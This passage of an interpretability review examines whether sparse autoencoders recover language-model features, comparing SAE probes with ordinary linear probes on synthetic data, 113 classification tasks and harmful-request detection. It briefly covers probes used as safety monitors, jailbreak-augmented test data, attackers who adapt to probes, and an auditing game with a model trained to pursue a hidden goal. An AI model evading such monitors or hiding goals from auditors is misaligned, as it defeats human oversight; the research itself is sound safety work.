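- Most features belong to hierarchies. There are 128 trees, in which each feature has four children down to a depth of three, which accounts for 10,880 features. A child can be active only with its parent, and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal".
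- Weak random correlations link features outside and across the trees.

The researchers trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each. They scored the directions by pairing each latent with a different true feature to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaging the similarity over the pairs. They scored the firing by treating each latent as a detector of its closest feature and computing its F1 score.

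No design recovered the features fully. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best in both direction and firing, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a latent as firing whenever it is above zero, whereas each probe had a threshold tuned to maximize its F1.

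The best L0 also depends on the score, because a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which uses the same artificial features, found that an SAE's directions stayed accurate at a high L0, but the SAE more often activated them at the wrong times.

#### Reconstruction from overlap

Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but scored poorly on both directions and firing. Unlike an ordinary encoder, matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts the projection onto that direction, and repeats on what is left.

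Subtracting the projection onto any direction, whether or not it belongs to a feature, removes a fraction c² of the remaining squared error, where c is the cosine similarity between that direction and the remainder. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, so a single step removes 1.7% of the error by chance. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.22, and a step removes 5%. This kind of search can gain more from chance alignment when there are more directions relative to the number of dimensions.

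Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the features the same and varied the space from 256 to 1,536 dimensions. As the overlap between features grew, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features' directions and firing less accurately. This result supports the reason Bricken and colleagues gave in 2023 for avoiding strong solvers.

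The test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that ordinary encoders can also reconstruct well from wrong directions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features, meaning that some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered the whole dictionary. The median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was between 0.5 and 0.7, while recovery required 0.95. The codes were about ten times denser than the true ones, which makes the good reconstruction less surprising. In the simplest version of this problem, the solution with the lowest loss merges the nested features into one latent, but none of the 200 SAEs did that. Training had evidently not reached the best solution, so a theory of which solution minimizes the loss may not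 predict what an SAE learns.

### From known features to language models

The board games, the name task and the artificial data support the claim that SAEs recover real structure, but only partly. SAEs find little of the chess board in an untrained network, they edit names better with learned directions than with frozen ones, and in SynthSAEBench their directions are much closer to the true ones than random directions would be. But they also split features, combine them, and miss some entirely.

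These errors occur even in SynthSAEBench, where every activation is constructed as a sparse sum of overlapping directions. An SAE's failure on a language model is therefore weak evidence against superposition, because SAEs fail in similar ways when superposition is certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and argue that the limiting factor is the SAEs and their training, not the superposition hypothesis. That must be true of their own data, but it remains a conjecture for language models, where a mismatch between the hypothesis and the model's representations could also contribute to the errors.

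The chess and name tests seem to offer more direct evidence for the superposition claim. The chess network has 512 dimensions, and linear probes read most of 768 properties from them. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues likewise describe their supervised dictionaries as exhibiting superposition. An attention head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, and the task's 100,000 combinations imply roughly 200 names in each role.

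In both cases, however, the properties exclude one another, because a square holds at most one piece. If the network placed the 12 kinds of piece at equal distances around a circle, with an empty square at the center, a linear classifier could pick out each kind, and the 64 squares would need only 128 dimensions. This is superposition if each kind of piece on each square counts as a feature, because 768 features then share 128 dimensions. It is not if each square counts as one variable with 13 values, because 64 variables fit in 128 dimensions without sharing any.

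The artificial data also had to assume what researchers most want to know about language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate, or how deep their hierarchies go, and that some concepts may not lie along single directions. They call the benchmark a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on simple linear features is unlikely to work on real ones. This inference is safer than assuming that a design that succeeds on the benchmark will work on real features, but a failure may partly reflect the width of the SAEs. They had a quarter as many latents as there are features, and an SAE that narrow can lower its squared error by mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well, though nobody can check this.

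In chess and the name task, people chose the list of features, so it may be incomplete. A dictionary gets no credit for finding a feature that the network uses but nobody thought of. The list is close to complete for chess pieces, but no comparable list exists for a model trained on the whole web.

The recovery rates from these tests also can't be carried over to a real model. Shi and colleagues point out that the published percentages come from different data, SAE designs and matching rules. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with equally common features, recovery ranged from 0.03% for Matryoshka SAEs to 99.9% for TopK SAEs, but in SynthSAEBench the Matryoshka design performed best.

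## Linear probes on 113 classification datasets

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Probing is a good test because many people already train classifiers on a model's activations to detect properties such as dishonesty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions chosen to favor them.

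### Two ways to train a probe

Both kinds of probe start from the activation x at the last token of a text, where the model has processed everything before it. The ordinary probe is a logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · x + b).

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A penalty on the squared weights (an L2 penalty) discourages large weights.

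An SAE probe is a logistic regression on the k latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. SAEBench's sparse-probing test selects latents the same way. An L1 penalty on the probe's weights pushes some of them to zero.

This way of choosing latents has a weakness, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026). Latents differ in their typical strength, so a strong latent that separates the classes poorly can displace a weaker one that separates them well. The paper reports that in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, correcting for scale helped when k was below 32 but was unnecessary for larger k. The main experiments used k = 16 and k = 128, so the flaw may have reduced the accuracy of the k = 16 probes.

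The different penalties probably matter less. Tillman and Mossing (2025) used the same two penalties in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* and saw no difference in performance when they varied the type of penalty.

### Why SAE probes might win

An SAE probe works with less information than an ordinary probe, because the encoder loses some and selecting only k latents discards more. It may still have an advantage because it has fewer ways to fit the training data by accident.

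In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of d + 1 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. Gemma-2-9B's activations have about 3,500 dimensions, so an ordinary probe could fit 1,024 training examples perfectly even with random labels, and only the penalty prevents this. A probe on 16 fixed latents can fit arbitrary labels for at most 17 points, though using the labels to choose the latents gives it some extra flexibility.

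If one latent already tracks the concept, a probe should need only a few examples to find it, and wrong labels should do less harm. Suppose the task is to recognize grammatical sentences and the dictionary has a latent for grammaticality. If someone flips a fifth of the labels at random, few other latents will match the flipped labels, so the probe has little to overfit with. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the paper's lead authors, gave this reasoning in an earlier forum post, and Tillman and Mossing also expected latents to be a better basis for probes.

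### The datasets and the test

The 113 tasks are all yes-or-no questions. Some are easy, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. In preliminary tests, the number of latents hardly mattered, but SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, so they chose the SAE with the highest available L0 at each width. They repeated the core experiments on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

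The baselines for the SAE probes were five methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors (which assigns a text the label of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Each method had ten possible settings. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

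The main test simulates a practitioner who can choose from several methods, which the researchers call a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on held-out validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUC measures how much the practitioner gains from having an SAE.

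Choosing the best method by test score would make almost any added method look useful, even a redundant one. If two methods are equally good and their test scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation s, the higher score is on average s/√π, or about 0.56s, above the true value.

### Results in five conditions

The first condition is standard, with plenty of balanced data. The other four are more difficult, and the researchers hoped SAE probes would do better in them.

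| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Methods with and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Methods with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | Methods with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
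| Label noise | 11 levels, from 0 to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, with 300 altered test examples each | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

For label noise and distribution shift, the researchers compared single probes because they could not choose between probes using validation data that no longer resembled the test data.

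In the difficult conditions, the selection procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, partly because ties went to the SAE probe and were common with very few examples. A direct comparison without the selection step led to the same conclusion, with logistic regression ahead on average in every condition. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes also failed to improve on the baselines when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled.

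#### Why SAE probes failed under distribution shift

Some of the shifted test sets were translations. In one case, the researchers trained probes to detect "living room" in English text and tested them on French. One latent detected the English phrase with an AUC of 0.999 but scored only 0.64 on the French texts because it did not fire on the French phrase. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels attribute such failures to the SAEs' mostly English training text.

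Irrelevant latents explain less of the problem. For three tasks, the researchers had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but failed on the third. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. In the "living room" task, the second model ranked a latent described as laboratory equipment last, yet that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts.

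Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness under distribution shift when they used SAE probes to detect harmful requests.

### How the verdict changed

The forum post, originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, had reached a more favorable conclusion a few months earlier. On more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on roughly 40% of the datasets, and at higher noise levels they won on more than 60%.

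The two results are compatible for scarce data. SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses with few examples, and a method that wins a third of the time helps only if the practitioner can tell when to use it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels explain that they saw promising wins on some very noisy datasets when they took the best test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably identify the better method, so the wins were probably luck.

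The reversal on label noise is harder to explain because the SAE changed as well. The post used 100 latents from an SAE with a million latents, while the paper used 128 from one with about 16,000. The paper also added nearly 50 datasets.

### Spurious correlations and bad labels

Even if an SAE probe is no more accurate, its latents may reveal what it relies on. On one of the 113 tasks, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistical data and measurements, but the latent fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that the last token was more often a period in the AI texts and a space in the human texts. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about writing style.

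Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same flaw without an SAE. They ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the highest-scoring tokens, most of which were punctuation. This method works when the spurious cue dominates the probe, but Kantamneni and Engels think it could miss a cue that is only the second or third most important. An SAE probe lists its cues separately. They also found the SAE probe considerably easier to use, because public tools already provide descriptions and examples for each latent.

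A second case involves CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fires on ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical, but both the latent and an ordinary probe flagged it.

To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers had three language models label 1,000 sentences and took the majority label for each. It differed from the dataset's label for 25% of the sentences, whereas a panel of human judges in the original CoLA study disagreed with 13% of the labels. The 25% is a rough figure because the models' answers depended on the prompt.

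The single latent, a 128-latent SAE probe and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate overall when scored against these verdicts. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabeled, the single latent did best and the ordinary probe did worst by a wide margin. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the latent's advantage on those sentences must be offset by a disadvantage on the others. If a quarter of the sentences were mislabeled, for example, a 12-point lead on them would imply a 4-point deficit on the rest. The latent follows CoLA's labels less closely than the ordinary probe does, whether or not the labels are correct.

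### Probes that use every token

The last token is a poor place to look for a property that is spread over a whole text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset about biological weapons. For both kinds of probe, they used max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each SAE latent or raw activation coordinate anywhere in the text. Max-pooled raw activations are a weak baseline because a single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is hard to use.

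Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns two directions, q and v. Its score for a text with activations x₁, x₂, … is

α₁(v · x₁) + α₂(v · x₂) + …,

where each weight αₜ is proportional to exp(q · xₜ) and the weights sum to 1. The direction q determines which tokens count, and v reads the property from them.

The researchers ran three comparisons on a random sample of datasets:

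| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage of pooling disappeared when the baseline could also use every token. For example, on the task of recognizing whether a New York place name belongs to Manhattan, the ordinary last-token probe scored 0.780, the best SAE probe scored 0.805, and the attention probe, which uses every token, scored 0.872.

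The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the three percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from nine wins to four shows how much the result depends on the baseline. With only four wins, the 8.7% figure is too imprecise to show how often a practitioner would benefit.

### Objections and conflicting results

Better SAEs might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The lead authors accept that some future SAE might be useful, and limit their negative conclusion to current ones.

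SAE probes may also improve with a different recipe. On almost every dataset, they became more accurate as k, the number of latents, rose to 512, the largest value tested, so the main experiments with 16 and 128 latents understated the accuracy they can reach. Gallifant and colleagues obtained a positive result on safety-related datasets by using the whole dictionary, pooling over tokens and converting each latent to on or off, but they compared their probes only with last-token baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion, it made their pooled SAE probes worse. They argue that researchers should put as much effort into improving the baseline as into improving SAE probes.

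*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that the two studies need not conflict, because they differ in their activations, pooling, latents, classifiers and baselines. A decisive comparison would keep the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget the same and vary only the parts in dispute.

The company Goodfire reports a clearer success in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). It trained probes on synthetic messages to find names, addresses and other personal information, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal information than ordinary probes or attention probes did, and their accuracy dropped less on real data. They did not beat ordinary probes on English-only data. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier work, including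 the large shift between synthetic and real messages, its smaller dictionary, and the need to label individual tokens instead of whole texts. The result is evidence that SAE probes can sometimes work better, though it covers only one task and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it.

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison, because the study used one layer for all 113 tasks. If the model represents a concept clearly at layer 10 but only indirectly at layer 20, an ordinary probe at layer 20 can still combine hundreds of weak signals, while a sparse probe cannot. Someone replied that this does favor ordinary probes somewhat, but predicted that testing more layers would make little difference. The study's results don't settle the question, because the layer was chosen by average baseline performance.

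The same commenter argued that a concept that people can name may not be a single feature in the model. Gemma probably has no single feature for "this headline ran on the front page", so even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. The earlier post offers some support for this explanation, since SAE probes tended to do better relative to the baselines on tasks that a single latent could do.

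The reply accepted that SAEs might faithfully capture the model's own concepts instead of the ones people want to detect. In that case the results would matter little to someone using SAEs to discover unknown features, but SAEs would still be less useful for practical detection. The paper also concedes that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The objection is therefore a much better defense of the claim that SAEs recover the model's features than of the claim that SAEs are useful.

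### Reading features that overlap

The superposition claim is even less affected, because a linear probe can read a feature whose direction overlaps with others. If x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, a probe with weights w computes

w · x = a₁(w · f₁) + a₂(w · f₂) + … + aₘ(w · fₘ).

Detecting the first feature requires the first term to stand out from the sum of the others. This is possible even when m is larger than the number of dimensions, if few features are active at once and the overlaps are small.

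A linear probe can detect a feature even in the crowded plane with three features 120 degrees apart. In this example, each feature is either off or on at strength 1, and the probe classifies f₁ as on whenever f₁ · x is above 0.25. If f₁ is on, the projection is 1 when the other two are off, 0.5 when one of them is on, and 0 when both are. If f₁ is off, the projection is never above 0. The probe is right in seven of the eight combinations and fails only when all three features are on, because they cancel out. The same holds for f₂ and f₃.

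Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, which have far more features than dimensions, show this on a larger scale. Logistic regression probes for the most common features had an average AUC of 0.9999 and also beat the SAE latents. The objections about layers and human concepts cannot explain that gap, because every concept tested is a true feature of the data. Probes can therefore beat SAEs when superposition is certain, but they would also work well if every feature had its own perpendicular direction, so their win on the 113 datasets is consistent with both possibilities.

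Successful probing also doesn't show that a network uses superposition. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, that features can be linearly readable from an activation without the activation being a sum of those features. For example, if two on-off features lie along perpendicular axes, linear probes with suitable thresholds can detect the first feature, the second, "either" and "both", which makes four readable concepts from two directions. Linear probes can read only a limited number of independent features from a given number of dimensions, but 113 concepts in about 3,500 dimensions is far below that limit.

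## Linear probes for harmful requests and the replies

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied one task, detecting harmful requests, in more depth. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAE probes had performed worse than ordinary probes, and announced that the team would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Some replies dispute what the experiment tested, and others argue that SAEs are better suited to different tasks.

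### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data. Besides the true signal, which holds everywhere, a probe can learn spurious correlations found only in its training sources. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE has latents for them, then a probe limited to a few latents should learn the signal and have little capacity left for the spurious correlations.

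The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with harmless instructions from Alpaca. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply, such as a role-play. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a harmful text contains. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks absent from training and two new harmless framings, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. A harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

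An ordinary probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and were nearly perfect on new examples from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set, where the researchers had predicted they would do better.

The researchers suspected the training data was at fault, because the public SAEs for this model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts and never on the model's chat replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe, and training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about as well. Adding the probing prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

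In another experiment, the researchers removed the limit on the number of latents by training an ordinary probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, instead of on x. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than the original on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so the choice of latents cannot be the only problem.

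Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. It may also have latents for the spurious cues that are as clean as those for the signal, so making the probe sparse would not favor the signal over the cues.

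The SAE helped clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks. It separated them because Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, so some of the ordinary probe's success on unfamiliar prompts may be due to the SAE.

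### Probes on harder tests

The score of 0.999 is weak evidence of how well probes work on other data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish Alpaca prompts from one set of harmful prompts at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources but fell sharply on other harmful prompts. A Gemma-3-27B probe trained on the harmful set ForbiddenQuestions recognized none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful. Random guessing would have caught half of them, so the probe had learned a misleading cue, probably that questions are harmful and instructions are not. This is the reverse of the cue that Smith and colleagues found.

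Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless versions as harmful, but classified most of them correctly once they were rephrased. Simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to their training data.

The probe itself therefore needs a text-only classifier as a control. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) includes this control on XSTest, which pairs prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Probes trained on other XSTest prompts beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC across four models. On a second collection of prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to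 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The activations contain information about harm beyond the vocabulary, but the probes also respond to alarming wording.

Ordinary probes scored lower on unfamiliar datasets but still outperformed a classifier on SAE latents. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested each classifier on a dataset excluded from its training. The AUC of an ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 under standard cross-validation to 0.912, while the SAE classifier reached 0.838. The ordinary probe used layer 31 and the SAE classifier used layer 27, but ordinary probes were about equally accurate at both layers, so the difference in layer probably does not explain the gap.

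Fomin also measured which latents act as markers for a dataset. If w is a latent's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out of training, the retention score is

r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w).

A latent that detects attacks in general should score near 1. A much lower or negative score means the latent's contribution depended on one dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents were shortcuts of this kind, which supports Smith and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs represent spurious cues as readily as the signal.

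DeepMind has since put probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones. One remedy was to use the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average over tokens, so that a long text does not dilute a short harmful passage. The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining a probe with the language model, which received only the uncertain cases (less than 10% of the total), missed fewer attacks than using the language model alone. But the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the probe, and the main comparison did not include SAE probes.

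### The decision and what followed

Smith and colleagues based their decision on this experiment, the 113-dataset study, negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and known flaws of SAEs. They thought that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple baselines. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior, and did not advise everyone to stop working on them.

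The team has kept to this position. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. In it, the team also regretted spending much of 2024 on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, work that had taught it little about what SAEs could do. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

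The same month, the team released a much larger collection of SAEs and transcoders, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE for a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model, much as the probing study had recommended. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, attribute the release to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models produce complex behavior. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is still a lower priority for the team.

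### What a strong baseline shows

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, discussed the study with Nanda in an online exchange. Marks had noticed that people often later find competitive simple baselines for tasks where SAEs at first seemed to do best. He concluded that these tasks were less impressive than people had thought, so success on them was weaker evidence for SAEs. He also concluded that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than people had thought, which makes the whole field less important.

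The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. If a linear probe exposes a spurious correlation as well as an SAE does, the credit mostly moves from one interpretability tool to another, whereas an ordinary text search that does the job makes interpretability as a whole less necessary. Marks groups a probe used only as a classifier with text search, because nobody uses its direction to understand the model.

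Marks also argued that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he said, a sparse probe on its latents might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. He would accept a test in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use.

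Nanda replied that he would have been content with a small deficit, but that a large gap implies the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAE is poor. If the model has no such concept, the result does not count against the recovery claim. Another commenter therefore suggested predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, since that depends on the model's version of the concept. That would be a better test of recovery. But Marks's objection about sparse classifiers does not apply to the probe on reconstructions, which could use every latent at once. That probe still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

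### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, the main published reply, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept the negative results but limit their scope. They argue that SAEs have failed at tasks where the user names a concept in advance, such as detecting it or steering toward it, but have succeeded at tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept. An unknown concept need not be new to science. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

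Peng and colleagues give a reason for the difference. A latent that misses half the examples of its concept makes a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept to a researcher, who can then label the data for that concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks. This check catches false suggestions but not concepts that have no latent, because those are never suggested. The tests with known features showed that SAEs leave some features out.

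The reply's best-controlled case is using SAEs to find hypotheses about text. In an earlier study, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that summarize whole texts), picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts, a prompted language model, or the embeddings without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. These are serious baselines for discovery, although Movva is also a lead author of the reply. The result supports the claim that SAEs are useful for analyzing headlines, which could be true even if the embedding model itself doesn't use the SAE's directions.

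In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. Just after the model finished a line ending in "it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the word. The study used a relative of the SAE, and Peng and colleagues cite no competing method for this case. It therefore shows that sparse dictionaries can reveal an unexpected mechanism, but not that a simpler method would have missed it.

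Critics and defenders of SAEs both cite a third case, an "auditing game" in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it, partly with SAEs. The case is weaker because semantic search, which ranks passages by how close their meaning is to a query, later proved a good baseline on the model's training data. Marks sees this mostly as evidence against the need for interpretability. Google DeepMind adds that some of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search, and it doubts that this would work in a realistic case.

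A search also requires knowing what to look for and having access to the data. An auditor may have no particular suspicion, and a user of a published model often cannot search its training data. An SAE needs neither, but it does need access to the model's activations. The auditing result therefore shows that a search can replace an SAE under favorable conditions, but it does not show which is better under harder ones.

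Marks is interested in tasks that fall between known and unknown concepts, where people can name the unwanted concept but have no labeled data that isolates it. Using biographies like those in the spurious correlation removal test, he and his colleagues took a profession classifier and removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender. They didn't need examples that separated profession from gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks says makes him less confident that the method would succeed on a harder problem. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that such tasks would be common, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

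In the same exchange, the team member compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels and can suggest useful ideas without finding the true categories. Marks largely agreed, saying he had already been treating SAEs in roughly this way. On this view, success at discovery is weak evidence for the recovery claim.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Finding personal data is a known-concept task, yet the SAE probes that Goodfire built for the Japanese company Rakuten generalized from synthetic to real messages better than ordinary probes did. Rakuten deployed them. Some details in Goodfire's report affect how much of this success can be credited to the SAE.

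The strongest rival to the SAE probe was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a prediction had to cover exactly the right words, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company already running them can add new ones at little cost, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task.

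The probes also used different classifiers, a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the ordinary one. Both are built from decision trees, which usually split the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE latents better than the raw coordinates of an activation, because a single latent often has a meaning of its own and a single coordinate usually does not. Goodfire says it chose the best classifier for each kind of input, and the SAE probe also beat an attention probe on raw activations, which does not rely on splitting one coordinate at a time. But the SAE probe beat an attention probe on SAE latents too, so the choice of classifier contributed to the result.

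Google DeepMind calls the case an interesting counterpoint but notes that the SAE probe lost on English-only data. That comparison used the synthetic training distribution, and the SAEs differed between languages, so it does not show whether SAE probes would win on real English messages. In a separate test with deliberately wrong labels, the SAE probes were generally better even in English.

Goodfire also reports that prompted language models of comparable accuracy cost 10 to 500 times as much as its probes. Ordinary probes have the same advantage, so this is an argument for probes in general.

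### Matching by rare latents

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, report success at finding an item's counterpart in another formal system without any labels. For example, a theorem written for the proof checker Lean has a counterpart in another checker's notation, and "TrainStation" in one database corresponds to "RailwayStation" in another.

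Their method has three steps:

1. Run each item through a language model in its usual context and average the SAE's codes over the item's tokens.
2. Multiply each latent's value by log(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of items in a reference collection and n is the number on which the latent fires. Negative weights become zero.
3. Rank the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted codes to that of the query.

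With 1,000 items, a latent that fires on 999 of them gets a weight of zero, and one that fires on nine gets a weight of 4.6. Search engines have long weighted words this way, so that common words such as "the" count for less than rare ones.

The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right candidate comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. "Text" is the best of several methods that compare only words or characters. The random dictionary matches the SAE in width, sparsity and rarity weighting.

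| Task | Text | Raw activations | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Arabic to English terms | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
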